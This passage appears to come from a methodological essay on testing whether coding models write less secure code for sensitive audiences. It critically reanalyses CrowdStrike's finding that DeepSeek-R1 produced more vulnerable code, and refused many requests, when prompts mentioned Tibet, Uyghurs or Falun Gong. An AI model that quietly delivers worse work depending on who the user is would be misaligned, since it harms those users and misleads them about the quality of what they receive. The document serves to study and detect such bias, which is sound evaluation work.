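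Counting flaws per line of code is a form of the same adjustment. In the *SecDrift* tests, the five models that reliably produced code wrote 15% to 45% more of it for the sector prompts than for the neutral ones. If the flaw count had stayed the same, flaws per line would have fallen by 13% to 31% with no improvement in security.

Dropping programs that lack a certain feature can be just as misleading. CrowdStrike found that 35% of DeepSeek-R1's applications for the Uyghur community hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. If the model rarely gave fan-club sites a login, the few that had one might come from unusually thorough runs, so their rate of insecure hashing might not be a fair comparison for the 35%.

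Counting flaws only in the parts that the prompt asked for is safer, because those parts should exist whatever the label. CrowdStrike gives the example of payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. With the label, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, used an insecure method to read users' data and produced invalid PHP, but the code was secure without it. An unrequested login could hardly explain these mistakes, though this is a single example that CrowdStrike selected.

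### Specifying the features in advance

A cleaner way to measure the direct effect is to specify the features before the model starts. The researcher lists every page, input and type of user, states whether there is a login, and instructs the model to add nothing else. The model then has little left to infer, so the total effect of the label should be close to the direct effect for that set of features.

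The choice of features can still decide the result. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. The drug seems useless if you keep the patient off aspirin, but it works if you give aspirin throughout. Similarly, a model might write insecure logins for Uyghur groups and good code otherwise. A specification without a login would not reveal this, so testers need some specifications with sensitive features such as logins and some without.

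Pearl's "controlled direct effect" is the drug's effect when the researcher sets how much aspirin patients take. The "natural direct effect" is the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Experiments can't usually measure the natural effect, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug at once. Coding tests can get fairly close. A tester could run the prompt many times without a label, list the features of each program, and use those lists as specifications for new runs with and without the label. This would give the label's average effect over the features that the model normally builds. The result resembles the "interventional" direct effect in the microbiome paper, which draws the intermediate step at random from its usual distribution.

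A specification should describe what the software does and leave the security decisions to the model. For example, it can say "Members log in with an email address and a password", which leaves room for mistakes, but it should not name the hashing method, because that choice is one of the decisions under test. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of browser extensions, found that models followed better practices when the prompt spelled out requirements such as checking where inputs come from. Such requirements could make the code so secure for every audience that a real bias would not show.

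Detailed prompts also draw attention to whatever they mention. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, their simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. A long specification might similarly make a model focus more on logins than a casual request would. The comparison between labels would still be fair, but the effect might be larger or smaller in everyday use. Testers who care about everyday use should therefore also run the casual request and report its total effect separately.

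A specification also can't rule out every guess. Dafoe and colleagues found that extra details corrected people's assumptions about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. A model that knows exactly which pages to build may still guess how many people will use the site or how long it has to last. In some responses, the model will also add features that go against the specification. Testers should keep these responses in the results, since the label may be the reason for the extra features.

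Gui and Toubia got better predictions by telling the model that the price was random. This would be risky in a test for bias, because it reveals the test, and the model might behave differently. Dafoe and colleagues had some success with a subtler method. They told readers that a country had been a fragile democracy and that an assassin's shot had either killed or only wounded its president, which decided whether democracy survived. The readers then had less reason to infer anything else about the country from its form of government. A tester could similarly explain in every prompt that a contractor is building identical copies of a site for a list of organizations, and then name the organization that will receive this copy.

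## Hold the task fixed and change only the audience

The surest way to give two audiences the same task is to write it once and change only the words that say who the code is for. Any difference in security must then come from those words or from chance. CrowdStrike did this in its main experiment, published in November 2025, and most of the design was sound. But the comparisons that attracted the most attention changed more than the audience's politics.

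### Writing the prompts

Testers should finish the specification before they choose any audiences, so that they aren't tempted to imagine what a Tibetan charity might want. They can also borrow their tasks. Cicalese and colleagues took theirs from LLMSecEval, a public set of 150 software requests based on common real-world weaknesses. The requests contain no security instructions, and each has a gap for the name of the programming language. The standing instructions can have similar gaps for the audience label:

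```
You are a helpful assistant that generates code for {organization} {place or group}.
```

Everything outside the braces should stay the same, down to the punctuation, because a single stray letter can change the security of the code.

The label also has to stay in one position. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* tested five ways to tell a model about the user, including a line before the task, a line after it and a block of structured data. Gemini 2.5 Pro reflected the user's background most reliably when the prompt said "You are assisting a developer with this background", so the study used that wording for every persona. A tester who puts "run by Uyghurs" at the top of one prompt and "for a football club" at the end of another may be measuring the effect of position. If the model shows its reasoning, the tester can also check whether the reasoning mentions the label. The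 user's nationality appeared in 30% of Gemini's reasoning traces but in only 9% of its final answers.

Many labels name both a type of organization and a place. One of CrowdStrike's was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". (An industrial control system runs machinery, for example in a factory or a water plant.) In a crossed design, the tester combines every organization with every place, and also tries each of them alone. With one organization and one place, there are four cells:

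| | No place | Based in Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| No organization | A | B |
| Industrial control system | C | D |

If the letters stand for vulnerability rates, D − C is the effect of mentioning Tibet when the code is for a control system, and B − A is the effect when the prompt names no organization. These may differ, since mentioning Tibet might change the code only when something dangerous is at stake. Statisticians call the difference, (D − C) − (B − A), an interaction. A tester who reports only D − A can't say whether Tibet or the control system changed the code. Booz Allen's comparison has the same problem, because the testers requested an admin console for a generic user and then for a US government agency (Help Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, 2026).

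Crossing is cheaper than it looks. Each response counts once towards the average for its place and again towards the average for its organization.

### Placebo labels

Even a crossed design can mislead if it compares each label only with no label. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* tested Gemini on the same 1,055 programming problems with no persona and with each of 18 personas. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems without a persona. Its score was lower with every persona, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Eight of the differences were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained significant after correction for the 18 comparisons.

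Gemini did worse with the Brazilian, Spanish and Indian personas than with none, so someone who had tested only the Brazilian ones might have concluded that it was biased against Brazilians. Perhaps any description of the user distracts the model a little. Or Gemini's single run without a persona may have scored high by chance, which would make all 18 personas look bad by comparison. The worst persona, an Indian non-binary junior developer, was 3.6 points below the run with no persona but only 2.2 points below the average of the other 17. The second model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, did better with every persona than with none, so adding a description didn't affect the two models in the same direction.

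Placebo labels control for the effect of adding any extra phrase to the prompt. A placebo should go in the same slot as the sensitive label and have the same grammar and roughly the same length. For example, "based in Bolivia" could be a placebo for "based in Tibet", and "run by Methodists" for "run by Uyghurs". The effect of interest is then the difference between the results with the sensitive label and the results with the placebos.

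One placebo isn't enough, because it will have its own quirks. Suppose a tester tries a sensitive label and 19 placebos. If the sensitive label has no special effect, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the most vulnerable code. If it does produce the most vulnerable code, the tester has some evidence of a real effect without relying on a statistical model of the noise.

Other comparison labels can help to explain an effect. One theory in the Washington Post's report was that DeepSeek's training data contains poorer code from regions such as Tibet. Bhutan, also in the Himalayas, probably contributes little code to the internet. If "based in Bhutan" degrades the code as much as "based in Tibet", politics becomes a less likely explanation. Similarly, a label naming the Yazidis, a minority persecuted in Iraq, could show whether a model reacts to persecuted groups in general or only to those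 that China dislikes.

### Checking that the requirements are equal

A computer can check whether two prompts are identical outside the slot. But testers who want natural prompts usually change more than the label. They might ask for a calendar of "cultural events" for one group and a calendar of "matches" for another, and then someone has to judge whether the work is the same.

People who can't see the group names should judge whether the versions ask for the same task, since a reviewer who already suspects the model may find differences that fit the suspicion. The tester can blank out the names and ask several programmers to list the features, inputs and security requirements in each version. If the lists differ, the tester should rewrite the prompts. The tester can also ask the reviewers to guess which version was for which audience. Random guesses would be right for 15 or more of 20 pairs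 only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the remaining wording reveals the audience.

This check shows only that the tester gave the model the same task for both audiences, since the audience label can still lead the model to add features.

### What CrowdStrike did

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in 10 categories, such as database interactions, web development and cryptography. Its prompts followed the template above, with the labels always in the same place. It ran each task five times with each of 121 label configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran DeepSeek-R1 directly instead of using DeepSeek's app, where extra filters could have affected the results.

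Another language model judged the responses, scoring each from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly selected responses using the same criteria. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags. A perfect judge would have an F1 score of 1.

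CrowdStrike published results for four models. Technology Decisions lists how often each wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no label:

| Model | Size in parameters | Vulnerable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Western reasoning model | 120 billion | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 19% |
| Distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 | 70 billion | 43% |
| Western model without reasoning | 70 billion | 51% |

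(Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A distilled model is a smaller one trained on a larger one's answers.) CrowdStrike doesn't name the two Western models. It says it also compared R1 with various others, and *DeepSeek Has ‘Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored* (Fu, 2025) gives Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's o3-mini as examples. Fu writes for *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper with links to Falun Gong.

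CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made R1's code significantly less secure, and that R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong. The effect on the distilled model was similar and often stronger. But the only vulnerability rate the report gives for any label in the main experiment, for any model, is the 27.2% for a control system in Tibet.

It does list all the labels. Thirteen name a particular organization, such as CrowdStrike itself or a large retailer. Eleven describe a type of organization or setting, such as "for a healthcare provider" or "in a highly sensitive environment". Eight are geopolitical: the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State.

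CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it combined these to get 121 configurations, but one reconstruction matches that number. Crossing 12 general context options (the 11 contexts plus none) with nine geopolitical options (the eight labels plus none) gives 108 combinations, and using each of the 13 named organizations alone brings the total to 121. Using the organizations alone would also make sense as a design, since adding geopolitical labels to them would create implausible clients, such as "CrowdStrike run by the Falun Gong".

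If the reconstruction is right, CrowdStrike used a crossed design, and its data include all four cells of the earlier table, with 250 responses in each. But some combinations would have been awkward or ambiguous. With no context, the pattern produces "generates code based in Tibet", where Tibet seems to describe the code. In "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers run by Uyghurs", the Uyghurs could run either the company or the hackers. This is a reason to compare places within each context as well as on average.

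The study is weaker on placebos. The healthcare provider and the retailer could serve as placebos for the other organizations, but none of the eight geopolitical labels is neutral. The closest is "based in the USA", and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* says that R1's most secure code was for American clients. A difference between Tibet and the USA could therefore reflect both worse code for Tibet and better code for the USA. A few neutral labels, such as "based in Bolivia", would have separated the two effects.

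### How much of the increase is due to Tibet

CrowdStrike's comparison of 27.2% with 19% is D − A in the table, and its report omits cell C, the rate for a control system with no place named. Uren made a related complaint that the report might be "cherry-picking particularly egregious results", because it gives no rate for Taiwan or Hong Kong, or for Tibet in any other context.

CrowdStrike's example of code that receives PayPal payment notifications has the same flaw. To get the secure version, CrowdStrike removed the whole phrase "for a financial institution based in Tibet", not just "based in Tibet". Fu describes the secure version as code for a financial institution, and says the code became insecure once the model was told that the institution was in Tibet. That would have been a better comparison, but it isn't the one in CrowdStrike's report.

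The missing figure may have appeared two months earlier, in a September 2025 Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's experiment. According to a passage quoted by Slashdot, requests for programs to run industrial control systems were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of the answers. The rate was 42.1% if the Islamic State would be running the systems. Requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code.

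If 22.8% is the rate for a control system with no place, three of the four cells are known:

| | No place | Based in Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| No organization | 19% | not published |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% (if this reading is right) | 27.2% |

Naming a control system would then add 3.8 points and naming Tibet another 4.4, so naming Tibet would account for only about half of the 8.2-point increase. We still wouldn't know whether naming Tibet has an effect without a control system, because the rate for that combination is unpublished. If it were 23.4%, naming Tibet would add 4.4 points with or without a control system, but if it were 19%, naming Tibet would raise the rate only when the prompt also named a control system.

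The Post's wording allows other readings. The 22.8% could be an average over all the control-system prompts, including those that mention the Islamic State and Tibet. Removing those two would leave an estimated average of about 19% to 21% for the other seven, depending on whether refusals count as responses, and the rate for Tibet would be 6 to 8 points higher. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* instead describes the figure as the rate for "standard responses". That is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's baseline of 19%, and the passage in Slashdot ties the figure to control systems.

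The arithmetic slightly favours the reading in which 22.8% is the missing cell. In a cell with 250 responses, every possible rate is a multiple of 0.4%, and both 27.2% (68 of 250) and 22.8% (57 of 250) fit. A rate averaged over about 2,000 responses could end in any digit and would fit only about a quarter of the time. The 42.1% doesn't fit, but R1 refused most requests for the Islamic State, so there would have been fewer than 250 programs to score. CrowdStrike might also have repeated or rescored the experiment between September and November, in which case the two figures wouldn't be comparable.

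The 4.4-point figure could also be too low. The Post singled out control systems because they were the riskiest type of request, and the highest of several measurements tends to be high partly by luck. If all 12 contexts had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate would still average about 23% with 250 responses per context. The true rate for control systems may therefore be below 22.8%, in which case more of the increase would be due to Tibet.

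### Whether it could be chance

The number of responses per cell also limits what a single comparison can show. The usual way to judge a difference is to divide it by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. The result is called z. With 250 responses in each cell, which is again a reconstruction, the average of the two rates is 23.1%, and the standard error is

√(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

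The difference of 8.2 points gives a z of about 2.2. If the label had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had planned to test only this label, but with 120 labels to compare with the baseline, we would expect three or four to differ this much by chance. The simplest correction for 120 comparisons requires a z of about 3.5. To meet that threshold, the rate for a control system in Tibet would have had to reach about 33%.

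The evidence for Tibet alone is weaker. If the right comparison is with 22.8%, the difference of 4.4 points gives a z of 1.1, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Tibet was also one of six places or groups on the list that are sensitive for the Chinese government. If the true rate for control systems were 22.8% regardless of place, the highest observed rate among those six would average about 26%, which isn't much lower than the 27.2% published for Tibet.

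These calculations treat all the responses as independent, but the same 50 tasks appeared with and without the label. Differences in difficulty between the tasks therefore cancel out, and the true standard error may be smaller. As an invented example, if 40 tasks had a vulnerability rate of 5% and the other 10 a rate of 75%, the overall rate would still be 19%, but the standard error would fall to about 2.5 points and z would rise to 3.3. However, any new phrase in the prompt, even a harmless one, makes the code safer on some tasks and less safe on others. If that adds the roughly 3 points of noise estimated earlier for 50 tasks, z drops back to around 2. CrowdStrike could do a better calculation from its results for each task.

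CrowdStrike may well have stronger evidence than the figure it chose to highlight. In the reconstructed design, each place appears in 12 contexts, which gives about 3,000 responses (only about 1,650 for Falun Gong, after refusals). Comparing those 3,000 with the 3,000 that mention no place would reduce the standard error to about 1 point, so a difference of 3 points would be convincing even after correcting for testing eight places and groups. Averaging over 600 different prompts instead of 50 would also reduce the noise from wording. CrowdStrike's statement about Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet may be based on averages like these. But it hasn't published them or the 50 tasks, and it doesn't say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for the number of labels. gersonkroiz, who tried to replicate the result and failed, also noted that many details of the design were missing.

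Readers could answer most of these questions from a table of nine averages, one for each place or group and one for none. The 12 rates behind each average would show whether one unusual context was responsible.

### Whether the labels were irrelevant

CrowdStrike argues that its labels were irrelevant to the tasks. This is a good answer to the objection that some audiences ask for harder software, because every audience in the main experiment asked for the same 50 programs.

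The argument is strongest for narrow tasks and for labels that name only a place. Code that receives notifications from PayPal must do the same thing in Tibet as in Texas. No plausible fact about Tibet would justify writing the secret values into the program, as R1 did in CrowdStrike's example. If such errors are more common with "based in Tibet" than with placebo labels, the model is doing worse work for Tibetans.

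The argument is weaker for some of the other labels. "For an industrial control system" gives technical information about the job, because such systems often involve old equipment that can't simply be switched off for an update. A sensible programmer might choose a different language or a more cautious design. "For a critical infrastructure system" and "in a highly sensitive environment" also give technical information. An unbiased model could write different code because of any of these labels, and the 27.2% comes from a prompt that contained one of them.

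Even an unbiased model can react to irrelevant words. Cicalese and colleagues cite an experiment by Mirzadeh and others in which adding one irrelevant clause reduced a model's accuracy by up to 65%. The useful hypothesis is therefore that a sensitive label has no more effect than a placebo.

CrowdStrike's existing data could partly test this. Twenty-four of its labels name an organization or setting without any of the eight geopolitical additions. A few, such as the company tracking Chinese hackers, might be sensitive themselves, but most are ordinary. A rate of 27.2% would look unusual if the ordinary labels all had rates between, say, 17% and 21%, but not if several reached 26%.

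### The Uyghur app and the football club

The argument about irrelevant labels doesn't apply to CrowdStrike's second example, the application for a Uyghur community, because the audience was part of the request. CrowdStrike says the prompt contained many of the trigger words it had identified, and the finished application was called "Uyghurs Unchained".

The two requests may have asked for the same features but for different kinds of software. The Hacker News' *Chinese DeepSeek-R1 AI Generates Insecure Code When Prompts Mention Tibet or Uyghurs* (2025) says that the first was for an Android app where members could register, sign in, log out and see all the users in an admin panel, and that CrowdStrike used "the same prompt" for a football fan-club website. The worst flaw in the Uyghur application was that it didn't keep track of who had logged in, and popular web frameworks come with tools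 for this. But CrowdStrike's own caption calls the application a web app, so The Hacker News may have been mistaken about Android.

If the features and the platform were the same, the example counts heavily against R1. But so many trigger words changed at once that we still wouldn't know which part of the prompt was responsible. It might be the word "Uyghur", the subject of religion or the general impression of political activism.

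If the two sites had different features, R1 might write equally insecure code for any community that wants accounts and an admin panel. According to Fu, the open panel also exposed every member's email address and location. A fan club may have no reason to store its members' locations, in which case its site couldn't expose them.

Even if the features were the same, the comparison would still rest on a single pair of prompts. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it ran each one or how many of the fan-club sites had severe flaws. More runs would give a better estimate for these two prompts, but they wouldn't show whether the pattern holds for other applications.

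A better version would be fairly easy to run. The tester writes one specification for a members' website with registration, login, logout, an admin panel and a fixed list of personal details to store. The tester then changes only who the site is for, using a community centre, a Uyghur community centre, a football fan club and a Uyghur football fan club, plus placebos such as a Finnish community centre and a Finnish fan club. The tester repeats this with perhaps 20 other applications, such as a shop or a booking system. If R1 protects the admin panel for the ordinary and Finnish fan clubs but regularly leaves it open for the Uyghur one, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

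## Match tasks on difficulty when they cannot be identical

Some requests make sense for only one audience. A Uyghur association might want a website that converts documents from Arabic to Latin script, but a football club would have no use for one. Other requests already exist, for example in a company's logs, and the tester cannot change them. In both cases the tester has to compare different tasks, and the best substitute for an identical task is one whose code is equally hard to write securely.

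### Finding a counterpart

A website that converts Serbian documents from Cyrillic to Latin is a natural counterpart for the Uyghur converter. Both sites accept uploaded files and display text written by strangers.

The tester first removes the audience label and anything else that reveals the audience from both requests. Here, both become requests for a site that converts documents from one script to another using a supplied table. Otherwise, any comparison of the texts will count the audience names as differences between the tasks. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, explain why this is a serious problem for software that summarizes texts. A summary detailed enough to capture what a text is about usually also captures the words that define the groups, and then no text in one group seems comparable to any in the other. Daoud (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment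 Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, also recommends removing such words before adjusting for the rest of the text.

Masking can remove too much. If Uyghur groups request logins more often than football clubs do, the word "login" helps to predict the audience, but it also describes the work, so it has to stay. Placeholders should appear in both groups' requests, because a placeholder found only in the sensitive requests would identify them as sensitive.

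The tester then lists each task's security-relevant decisions, the CWE categories those decisions could expose, and its programming language and framework. Paired tasks should have the same language and framework and nearly the same decisions.

To measure difficulty, the tester next runs each stripped task several times on several reference models that are not suspected of the bias. The task's difficulty score is the average vulnerability rate across these runs. The suspect model shouldn't contribute to the score, because even a stripped request may contain hints. If the suspect model responds to them with worse code, the task will seem harder than it is. The tester would then pair it with a neutral task that really is harder, and the bias would disappear from the results.

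Finally, the tester pairs each sensitive task with the neutral task closest in difficulty, within a limit chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points. The tester then gives the suspect model the original requests, with the audiences restored. Small differences usually remain within the pairs, and *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes that researchers often use regression to adjust for them afterwards.

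The tester has to drop sensitive tasks that have no counterpart, and should report how many there were and what they involved. Suppose 45 of 60 sensitive tasks have a counterpart and the other 15 include all the encrypted messaging apps. The results then don't cover those apps, which may matter most to the audience.

### Why not ask programmers, or count words?

The tester needs to know how often models get each task wrong. Having programmers rate the tasks would be cheaper, but they would be judging how hard each task looks. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) makes the same distinction for exam questions, treating a model's estimate of a question's difficulty separately from its success in answering it. *RIDE* (2025) found that human ratings of competition mathematics problems didn't agree well with how models performed on them. The same may be true of security tasks. In Blain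 and Noiseux's tests, models did worse on integer arithmetic than on cryptography, which few programmers would expect.

Prompt length is an even weaker measure of difficulty. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran replaced general terms with industry terms, the prompts became 17% longer, but scanners didn't flag more of the programs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, vague prompts led to far more access-control flaws than precise ones of similar length.

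Reference models should come from several developers, because a task can be hard for one model and easy for another. *RIDE* argues against simple averages, which give every model's answers equal weight, and instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. But this method needs many models to serve as test-takers. When *RIDE* used only the 11 Qwen models in its sample, the difficulty scores agreed poorly with both human ratings and the models' accuracy. A tester with three or four reference models is probably better off with a simple average.

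The scores also depend on how the tester finds flaws. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's experiment, scanners flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks, so those six would seem equally easy. The researchers then read 15 programs from each of the six. They judged 14 of the 15 vulnerable for a task that risked cross-site scripting, but none for a task that involved checking security certificates. Matching on the scanner results would have treated these two tasks as equally difficult.

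### Matching on a noisy score

Even with a good way to find flaws, a difficulty score is only an estimate from a limited number of runs. Errors in that estimate can create a false gap between the audiences, however many pairs there are.

In an invented example, a pool of neutral tasks has an average true vulnerability rate of 16%, and a pool of sensitive tasks has an average of 34%. The tester pairs a neutral task and a sensitive task that both scored 25%. The neutral task's score is high for its pool. It may be harder than most, but it may also have had unlucky runs. The sensitive task's score is low for its pool, so it is more likely to have had lucky runs. If the tester measures both again, the neutral task's score will tend to fall and the sensitive task's will tend to rise, which is called regression to the mean.

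The size of the shift depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation in scores within a pool that reflects real differences between tasks. A reliability of 1 means that there is no noise, and 0 means that there is nothing else. On average,

true rate = pool average + reliability × (measured rate − pool average)

With a reliability of 0.6, the neutral task's expected true rate is 16 + 0.6 × 9 = 21.4%, and the sensitive task's is 34 − 0.6 × 9 = 28.6%. The sensitive task is harder by 7.2 points, though the tester believes the two are equally hard. An unbiased model would therefore seem to write worse code for the sensitive audience.

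Matching on a noisy score leaves a fraction of the original gap equal to one minus the score's reliability. Here the original gap is 18 points and the reliability is 0.6, so a gap of 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 points remains. Ham and Miratrix (2022) derived the general rule in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, while studying American schools that had changed principals.

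One remedy is to run each task more often. If ten responses per task give a reliability of 0.6, and the noise is independent from one run to the next, the false gap shrinks as follows:

| Responses per task | Reliability | False gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

The tester should spread the runs over several paraphrases, to reduce the noise from wording as well.

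The tester can also use separate runs for matching and testing. The scores used for matching agree because the tester chose the pairs that way. If the reference models attempt the paired tasks again, their new scores will average about 21.4% for the neutral tasks and 28.6% for the sensitive ones. The tester can then subtract this false gap from the suspect model's gap.

The subtraction is exact only if difficulty affects all the models equally. Suppose difficulty raises the suspect model's vulnerability rate by 1.25 points for every point it adds to the other models' rates. The suspect model's gap on the matched tasks would then be 9 points even with no bias, and subtracting 7.2 would leave a false gap of 1.8. Matching is still worthwhile, because without it the same subtraction would leave a false gap of 4.5 points (22.5 − 18).

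Selecting tasks by their past results causes the same problem. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models on 1,126 real requests, chosen because a scanner had flagged ChatGPT's original code. Some of those flaws were presumably due to chance, so even the original model would probably have done better on a second attempt. The old results would therefore overstate how hard the requests are.

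The third remedy, shrinkage, uses the formula above to pull each score towards the average of its own pool before matching. The resulting pairs look wrong because their raw scores differ. For example, a neutral task that scored 31% and a sensitive task that scored 19% belong together because both have an expected true rate of 25%. Pulling both pools towards a single overall average wouldn't help, because tasks with equal scores would still have equal scores afterwards.

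Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, tested a correction based on the same idea. They simulated studies of a treatment with no effect, where a standard test should have wrongly found an effect 5% of the time. When they matched on earlier outcomes, the test was wrong up to 29% of the time with single matches and up to 40% with weighted combinations of several. In a milder case, their correction brought the error rate back to 5% for normally distributed data, but the rate was as high as 12% when the data had more extreme values. Vulnerability rates are often close to 0% or 100%, so testers shouldn't rely on shrinkage alone.

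### Using logs of real requests

Logs show what people ask for, which invented tasks can't, and how much the rate of flagged code depends on the type of request. Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 82,843 that contained code. Their scanner flagged about 21% of the conversations that included hashing code, and it flagged 15% of the C and C++ programs for risky memory handling. After a manual check, they found weak random numbers in about 0.5% of the code that generated random numbers. An audience that often needs to store passwords will therefore get more flagged code than one that mostly writes simple games using random numbers.

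The tester should sort requests by what the user asked for, not by what the model produced. When users didn't name a programming language, ChatGPT chose Python for more than a third of the code. If an audience label changes the model's choice of language, adjusting for language could hide part of the harm. Using only the first request in each conversation is also safer, because users write later requests in response to the model's answers.

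With the requests sorted into types, the simplest adjustment is standardization, which asks what the overall rates would be if both audiences had sent the same mix of requests. The figures in this table are invented:

| Type of request | Share of sensitive requests | Vulnerable | Share of other requests | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and payments | 60% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| File handling | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
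| Simple pages | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| All requests | 100% | 34% | 100% | 19% |

The raw gap is 15 points. If the other audience had sent the sensitive audience's mix of requests, its rate would have been 30% (0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 10), leaving a gap of 4 points. If the sensitive audience had sent the other audience's mix, its rate would have been 21.5%, leaving a gap of 2.5 points. The two adjusted gaps differ because the model performs worse for the sensitive audience only on the first two types of request, which are more common in the sensitive mix. The 4-point figure is more relevant to the sensitive audience because it reflects the software they ask for.

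The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that avoids choosing between the two mixes. It splits the raw gap into two parts by using averages:

- Task mix: for each type, multiply the average of the two vulnerability rates by the difference in shares, then add up the results.
- Within-task difference: for each type, multiply the average of the two shares by the difference in vulnerability rates, then add up the results.

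In the example, the task mix accounts for 17 − 2.25 − 3 = 11.75 points, and the within-task difference accounts for 2 + 1.25 + 0 = 3.25 points. Almost four-fifths of the raw gap therefore comes from differences in what the audiences asked for.

In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published a more general version that uses regression and can handle many features at once, including numerical ones such as the number of endpoints. People often call the whole family the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, but *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods are identical only in special cases. One such case is when the outcome is yes-or-no, the requests are sorted into separate categories, and the analysis uses ordinary linear regression.

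They also point out that Kitagawa's method has the practical advantage of needing only the shares and rates. An AI company could publish a table like the one above without releasing any of its users' conversations, and outsiders could do the remaining calculations.

The within-task difference can reflect unobserved differences between requests as well as discrimination. Oaxaca originally interpreted the corresponding part of the wage gap between men and women as discrimination, but *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes that this part also includes the effect of anything the researcher didn't observe. Suppose that "logins and payments" combines logins, where the code is vulnerable 30% of the time, with payments, where it is vulnerable 50% of the time, and that these rates are the same for everyone. If payments make up three-quarters of the sensitive requests of this type and half of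 the others, the rates will be 45% and 40%, exactly as in the table. The apparent bias on this type of request would come entirely from a category that was too broad. Narrower categories reduce this risk but leave fewer requests in each one.

### How much hidden difficulty would explain the result?

However careful the matching, the sensitive tasks may be harder in some way that nobody measured. The tester can at least calculate how large this hidden difference would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a figure called the E-value for this purpose. If sensitive tasks are vulnerable *R* times as often as neutral ones, and *R* is greater than 1, then

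E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

CrowdStrike's rates of 27.2% and 19% give a ratio of 1.43. A difference between the tasks can't explain that result, because CrowdStrike used the same tasks for every label. If a study of matched tasks found the same ratio, the E-value would be 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43), or about 2.2. A hidden source of difficulty could then explain the whole result if it were 2.2 times as common among the sensitive tasks and made vulnerable code 2.2 times as likely. If one of these figures were lower, the other would have to be higher.

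Vague prompts may be a hidden source of the difference between sensitive and neutral tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, access-control flaws were 1.85 times as common with vague, junior-level prompts as with intermediate ones. By VanderWeele and Ding's formula, junior-level prompts would have to be about 2.9 times as common among the sensitive tasks as among the neutral ones to explain a ratio of 1.43. Even that would explain the full ratio only if every sensitive prompt was junior-level, compared with about a third of the neutral ones.

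Whether 2.2 is reassuring depends on what the tester has already accounted for. In a raw log, the hidden source could easily be that strong, because some types of request produce flagged code dozens of times as often as others. After the tester matches on language, framework and measured difficulty, the hidden source would have to be that strong beyond the effects of all three.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If each group has 250 responses, the number reconstructed earlier for CrowdStrike, and the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at about 1.03, which gives an E-value of only about 1.2. A slight hidden difference in difficulty would be enough to make the result compatible with chance. The E-value doesn't cover other problems, such as mistakes in scoring the code.

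### When there is nothing to compare

Suppose that in a log of coding requests, only Tibetan, Uyghur or Falun Gong groups ask for tools to get around internet censorship. The table of request types would then have an empty cell, because there would be no vulnerability rate for such tools when anyone else requests them. Standardization can't fill that cell, and a regression can estimate the missing rate only by assuming that these tools follow the same pattern as other software.

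The tester can check for this problem by training a program to guess the audience from the stripped requests. Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two audiences' requests can overlap, given the program's error rate. For example, if the program is wrong only 2% of the time, at most 20% of the requests (0.02 ÷ 0.1) can be of a kind that has at least a 10% chance of coming from either audience. Most of the remaining requests have no close counterpart from the other audience. The tester should then look at which words the program relied on. If it relied on a leftover name, the tester can remove the name and try again, but if it relied on "censorship" or "encryption", the audiences are asking for different things.

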